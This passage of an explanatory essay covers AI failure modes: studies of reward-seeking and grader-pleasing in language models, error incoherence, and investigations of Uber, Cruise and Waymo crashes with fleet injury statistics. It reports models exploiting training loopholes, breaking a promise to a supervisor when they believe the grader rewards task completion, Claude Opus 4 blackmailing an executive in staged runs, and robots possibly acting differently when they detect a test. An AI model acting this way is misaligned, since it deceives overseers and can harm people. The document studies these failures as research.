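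Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and cannot rule out harmful behaviour in others. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models from one company. The tests also measured decisions in text, but a robot has to carry out its decisions physically. An orchestrator might decide to wait for the owner, while an executor with poor control of the wheels still hits the owner.

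### Learning to please the grader

Safety training usually comes alongside a great deal of reinforcement learning that rewards models for completing tasks. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models trained in four games with deliberate loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This is a misspecified objective, as in version A, because exploiting the loopholes earned reward. The score in training comes from a grader, which is often another model, and a model might also learn the more general goal of doing whatever it believes the grader rewards. If the grader is always right in training, this is a proxy goal, as in version B, and ordinary test scores cannot reveal it.

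In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text showed that a grader would reward even ones. The model worked this out and answered 4.

To measure the tendency, they changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward a certain style of computer code and users prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. Both styles do the same job, so neither is better in itself. The measure is

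grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it).

If the first copy used the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The articles give the grader and users opposing tastes because describing the grader's taste alone might lead a model to adopt that style on the assumption that users liked it too.

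The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, stayed small. The method also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers knew in advance. In a model Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, the average gap was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

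The effect extended beyond style to whether the model kept its promises. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it could not complete its task without it. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion. The early version was much less sensitive to this belief. The result comes from one training run, and a deployed model would also have had safety training, which might weaken this sensitivity or merely teach the model that graders like honesty.

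One of the simplest tests an investigator could run after an accident with a delivery robot is to stand a dummy in its path, but the result would be unreliable if the robot behaved differently when tested. A robot with a language model as its planner might recognise the dummy as part of a test and stop because it expects a score. On an ordinary delivery, with no sign of being graded, the same robot might push past its owner. Nobody has shown this in a robot, but an investigator could guard against it by making some tests hard to distinguish from normal deliveries.

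Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues published in December, offers a mathematical framework for explaining why such traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. In an earlier model of the same idea, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could become dominant when training was varied enough, even if it was very rare at the start.

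A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training lasts 200 rounds, and a habit becomes 1.05 times as common in every round where it earns reward. If there is only one type of task, a narrow trick for that task and the habit of working out what the grader wants both earn reward every round, so both grow by a factor of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If the second habit starts out 1,000 times rarer than the trick, it is still 1,000 times rarer at the end.

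Now suppose the same 200 rounds cover 20 types of task, each with its own trick. Each trick earns reward in only ten rounds, so it grows by a factor of about 1.6. Grader-pleasing earns reward in all 200 rounds and still grows by a factor of 17,000, so it ends up about ten times as common as any single trick.

By the same calculation, training would favour any strategy that works in every task, including sincerely trying to do what users want. Reward-seeking does better than sincere effort only where the grader makes mistakes, so varied training is less of a threat if the grading is accurate. But varied training cannot expose reward-seeking the way it exposed the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, because moving the coin made that habit lose reward, while pleasing the grader earns reward in every graded task.

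### Consistent errors and erratic ones

All these accounts assume that a model's harmful actions serve some goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) questions how often that is true. It borrows a standard method from statistics that divides a system's errors into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many attempts at the same task, and variance measures how much the attempts differ. In the study, "incoherence" means the share of error that comes from variance.

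Suppose two robots should each stop two metres from their owner, and each makes three identical approaches. The first stops at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, so its average is a metre too close and variance accounts for less than 1 per cent of its error. The second stops at 1, 2 and 3 metres, so its average is exactly right and all of its error is variance. Only the first robot behaves as if it were aiming for the wrong distance.

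Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They conclude that future AI systems may cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal.

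That is a useful corrective to the staged dilemmas, but incoherence can rise without wrong goals becoming less harmful. If bias² stays at 1 while variance rises from 1 to 3, incoherence goes from 50 to 75 per cent, but the systematic part of the error is unchanged. Bias can also come from a capability failure instead of a wrong goal. For example, a robot whose distance sensor always reads a metre too high would stop too close every time.

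Rare harm also counts as mostly erratic under this measure. If a harmful run counts as 1 and a harmless run as 0, a model that does harm in a share p of identical runs has a bias² of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so its incoherence is 1 − p. Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, would have an incoherence of 4 per cent. A model that did the same in one run in 20 would have an incoherence of 95 per cent, even if its reasoning in that run was clear and directed at the same end. To find out whether such a run was a lapse or a deliberate choice, researchers would have to change one detail of the situation at a time and run each version many more than 20 times.

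## Deployed vehicles: crash investigations and fleet records

Investigators can't repeat a crash on a public road the way researchers can run a language model through the same staged dilemma hundreds of times, so they have to work from whatever the vehicle recorded. But the injuries are real, and nobody arranged the situation to produce a failure. In two crashes where self-driving cars hit pedestrians, the records are detailed enough to trace what happened in fractions of a second.

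### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

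| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
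| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel |

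The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its "goal", which was the software's guess, based on the type of object, about where it was heading. Whenever the woman's label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along her lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predictions put her in the car's path, although she was walking towards it.

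The correct label, "pedestrian", would have helped only if the software had kept it. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict that she would cross the road, but only while it continuously recognised her as a pedestrian.

A correct prediction could have come in time for the car to stop. The car was still about 48 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact. Under Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, it needed about 42 metres to stop from this speed, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

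The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If the car had started braking at once, it would have hit the woman at about 35 mph or a little less, instead of 39 mph.

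After that second, another rule allowed the software to brake as hard as its limits permitted only if this would prevent a collision, not if it would merely make one less severe. The software instead sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. This rule made almost no difference to the outcome, because only 0.2 seconds were left.

Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies, but the car did not alert her when it began withholding braking. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the previous five seconds and looked up about one second before impact. In the last three minutes she had looked down 23 times. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators.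 Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving.

The car's part in the crash was mainly a capability failure, because the software could not tell what the woman was or where she was going. The rule against braking just to make a crash less severe was a misspecified objective, since it gave no value to hitting somebody more slowly. The one-second delay was a deliberate trade-off that depended on an attentive human. Nothing in the record points to goal misgeneralisation. Uber's engineers wrote the rules that discarded data on the woman's movements and delayed the brakes, so the crash can be explained without supposing that training had produced a wrong goal.

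### San Francisco, 2023: a manoeuvre completed over a person

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped on top of her and then dragged her along the road. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) assembled a timeline from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by lawyers and one by technical investigators.

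The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side from a traffic light. The woman, crossing against the pedestrian signal, walked across the taxi's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened | Taxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | 13.5 |
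| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 |
| −2.0 | The taxi stops tracking her continuously | |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software orders the taxi to brake and steer | 19.1 |
| 0 | The taxi hits her, and the software registers a side impact | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
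| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, with her underneath | up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to stop the taxi | |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest | 0 |

The taxi could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay in its brakes. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi's software recognised her only intermittently. When it finally braked, it was reacting to an unidentified object in the road. Koopman describes this behaviour as consistent with "forgetting" a pedestrian.

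According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company had designed the taxi's software to choose between staying put and pulling out of traffic after a collision, depending on factors such as the impact's location and apparent severity. The software misclassified this frontal collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. The taxi had been stationary for about 0.05 seconds before it moved again. A remote assistant connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already moving.

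The car dragged the woman about 20 feet. At one point her body held it back so much that a front wheel spun. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The car eventually stopped because its movement was abnormal, without recognising that somebody was trapped. If it hadn't stopped then, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

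Of the investigated crashes, this one looks most like the thought experiment. The taxi was competent enough to continue its manoeuvre while pushing against a person's body, much as the delivery robot knocked its owner over and continued to the door. Cruise told the regulator that the fault could recur with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", as the kneeling owner was in the thought experiment. A bystander could easily have concluded that the taxi's only goal was to get out of the road.

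The evidence fits version C better, in which the robot never registered a person. When the taxi began to pull over, its software had a false description of the collision and no record of anyone underneath. A map error also contributed to the decision to move. Cruise said that an updated collision detection system would have kept the taxi stationary. If so, correctly detecting what it had hit would have been enough to stop the taxi from moving, without any change to its goal.

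Cruise had also designed the taxi to clear the road without requiring it to first establish where an injured person was. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged this design. A human driver who had hit something unidentified would have got out to look. By the definitions used here, the dragging was therefore a capability failure made worse by a misspecified objective (version A).

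Another part of the sequence comes closer to a learned proxy goal. While the woman was crossing the taxi's lane, the taxi more than doubled its speed because a machine learning system predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. This resembles the case of the delivery robot that trained only among people who stepped aside. But the woman did leave the lane in time, as predicted. If she had stopped there and the taxi had braked too late, the most likely explanation would still have been a bad prediction rather than a goal that gave no weight to hitting her. To show goal misgeneralisation, investigators would need evidence that the system predicted she would stay in the taxi's way and that the taxi drove on when it could have stopped.

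The published record doesn't rule out that some learned component had such a tendency. The technical report is heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The reports are good evidence of what the taxi did, but weaker evidence of why its software favoured one action over another.

### Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a small sign that swings out from the side. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began investigating Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, after media reports of a violation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A Waymo taxi had come out of a side street, crossed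 in front of a bus near children who were getting off, and driven round it.

Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). One part of the software keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and another predicts what other road users intend to do. After Waymo changed the prediction method in a software release dated 20 August 2025, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way.

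The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past the bus's extended stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. Engineers installed a correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before the formal recall.

On this account, the cars had a capability failure, because they incorrectly assessed whether they were holding up the bus, and a misspecified objective, because they prioritised moving out of the way over remaining stopped. Waymo corrected the second fault by reversing that priority. The recall is not evidence of goal misgeneralisation, because Waymo had deliberately designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles.

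The case does show how updating one component can expose a fault in another. The feature for priority vehicles had existed before August without causing this behaviour. The delivery robot in the earlier example became dangerous in a similar way, when a better prediction model showed that pushing its owner aside would save time. It is unclear whether Waymo's new predictions were better overall, but its cars also began to behave differently although their priorities had not changed.

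### Did the repair work?

Violations continued after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. Five happened after Waymo assured the district that the software was fixed, according to a district letter described by The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

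The best-documented violation after the update had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus in Austin that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally while it was stopped.

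Like the robot in the off-switch game, the car deferred to a person, who was wrong. A car that gave more weight to its own detection of the flashing lights might have stayed where it was. But if the software couldn't recognise the signals with confidence, the incident also involved a capability failure.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the opening document, in which NHTSA reported "a large number" of school bus incidents and found that most happened after Waymo finished the software update on 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure because a car can pass a bus without anyone reporting it.

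Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will also examine what caused the later incidents. The cause could be the original fault, remote assistants' mistakes, poor recognition of the signals or a combination of these. The cars may also have learned a tendency to keep moving around stopped buses, but no published evidence singles out this explanation. Continued violations after a repair do not by themselves show that the cars had learned a wrong goal.

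In November 2026 Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two faults, one of which was that they did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). As with the buses, a car could stop correctly and then set off too soon. An engineer would have to check whether the police and bus problems shared a cause before treating them as signs of a general preference for moving.

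### Injury rates across the fleet

Researchers compare crashes per mile to judge whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers, since individual failures do not show this. Waymo publishes the largest comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
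| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

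Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, using the reports that NHTSA requires from operators of automated vehicles. It estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and total miles driven, leaving out freeways. It then adjusts that rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. The serious-injury comparison is not adjusted this way. Uncertainty about unreported crashes therefore affects the size of Waymo's advantage but is unlikely to eliminate it.

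Waymo funds and carries out this analysis itself, so outside checks are useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US insurers fund, published one in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the comparison used 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles and about 222 billion miles of human driving. With only 64 crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 59 to 75 per cent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

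The two analyses are not fully independent. Both depend on crash reports and mileage from Waymo, and the company quotes the institute's chief research officer on its safety page under "Waymo Safety Research Partners". In San Francisco, the institute found 35 per cent fewer crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The institute's figure includes crashes without injuries, so both could be right, but the gap shows how much the results depend on which crashes are counted and which benchmark is used. In Austin, the institute found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

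Insurance claims offer a check that does not rely on police reports. Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles were 88 per cent lower for property damage and 92 per cent lower for bodily injury than those of human drivers, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's safety research includes a collaboration with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers.

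All this evidence indicates that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. *Rise of the machines*, the institute's study, limits its results to the driverless vehicles it examined. Those results do not carry over to another company's cars, to freeways or to a small robot on a garden path.

### How a safe average can hide a dangerous fault

An average injury rate adds up many situations. In symbols,

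injuries per mile = Σ_s f(s) × h(s),

where f(s) is how often the car meets situation s per mile, and h(s) is the chance that it injures someone there. If f(s) is tiny, h(s) can be close to 1 without much effect on the total. A car could handle ordinary traffic far better than people do and still fail almost every time someone was lying under its bumper.

After the San Francisco crash, Cruise estimated that the fault in its cars could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that common would cause 3 to 27 such collisions over the 271.3 million miles in Waymo's record. Even 27 more injury crashes would only reduce Waymo's advantage from 82 to about 80 per cent.

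The fault would be clearer in data on serious injuries, but only at the upper end of the estimate. If all 27 collisions caused serious injuries, the 95 per cent reduction would fall to about 48 per cent. With 3 such collisions, it would still be about 90 per cent. The school bus violations injured nobody, so they would not appear in either figure.

Uber's record before the Tempe crash also gave little warning. From September 2016 until the crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. The fleet had driven the route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times.

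Even a perfect record gives limited reassurance about rare events. If a failure happens λ times per mile on average, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−λN), which falls to 5 per cent when λN is about 3. So 271.3 million miles without a particular failure would give 95 per cent confidence only that it happens less than once every 90 million miles or so.

That calculation assumes the cars and their surroundings stay the same. Waymo deployed its August 2025 release widely in mid-September, and the first known school bus violation of this kind followed on 22 September. Miles driven with earlier software could not have revealed a fault that appeared only with the new release.

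A learned proxy goal would be especially easy to miss in an average, because it does no harm in the situations that were common in training, and those are likely to be common on the road too. Fleet records are still useful evidence against some proxy goals. If Waymo's cars had learned to drive at any pedestrian who did not step aside, they would presumably have injured far more than seven pedestrians. But the records cannot rule out a wrong goal that affects behaviour only in very unusual situations.

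Pedestrian injuries were so few that investigators could examine each one separately. For example, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle. The crash alone is no evidence about the car's goal, since any driver may have too little time to stop when a child appears suddenly. Investigators would need to know when the software first detected the child and what it did next.

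### Logs that could reveal a proxy goal

In a letter to Waymo about the school bus incidents, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, synchronised with the car's planned path, its speed and the paths it predicted for other road users. It also asked for an explanation of each decision, a record of any remote assistance and details of relevant software changes.

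Such records could distinguish between the main explanations for the Cruise crash, which camera images alone could not do. A log consistent with a wrong goal would show that the taxi had correctly located the woman underneath it, predicted that she would stay there, and planned to pull over anyway. In the actual crash, the taxi misclassified the collision and lost track of her.

The options a planner rejected are also evidence. If a log showed that the planner had evaluated staying still, predicted that moving would injure someone, and still scored moving higher, that would be strong evidence that perception and prediction were not at fault. It would not distinguish a misspecified objective from goal misgeneralisation, because engineers might have given the planner those scores or rewarded them in training.

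To tell them apart, investigators would need the reward formula, to see how it scored the harmful action, and a record of the situations used in training. NHTSA did not specifically ask for either in the twelve numbered requests in its letter.

The letter includes a question about how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus. Twenty violations in 40 encounters would suggest a regular pattern, while 20 in 100,000 would suggest that violations happened only under unusual conditions. Investigators could look for those conditions by comparing the violations with similar encounters in which the car waited.

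Some driving networks turn camera images directly into a path, without listing recognised objects or scoring alternative plans. Their ordinary logs might contain little more than images and steering commands. Investigators would then have to replay the recorded scene through the same software with one detail changed, as researchers did when they found shortcuts in simulated planners. Investigators might move the person to the side of the road, make the person stand up, or remove the bus's priority over other traffic.

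If the car waited for a standing person but drove at one lying down, the fault could still be in its perception. The evidence for a proxy goal would be stronger if the software's internal activity identified both people equally well and the car had already shown that it could stop within the same distance.

Investigators can replay an incident only if the company keeps the exact software that was driving at the time and enough recorded sensor data to rerun that software on. Waymo replaced the software involved in the school bus recall across its whole fleet in 12 days. Replaying the scene on the corrected version could show whether the repair worked there, but not why the earlier version had driven on.
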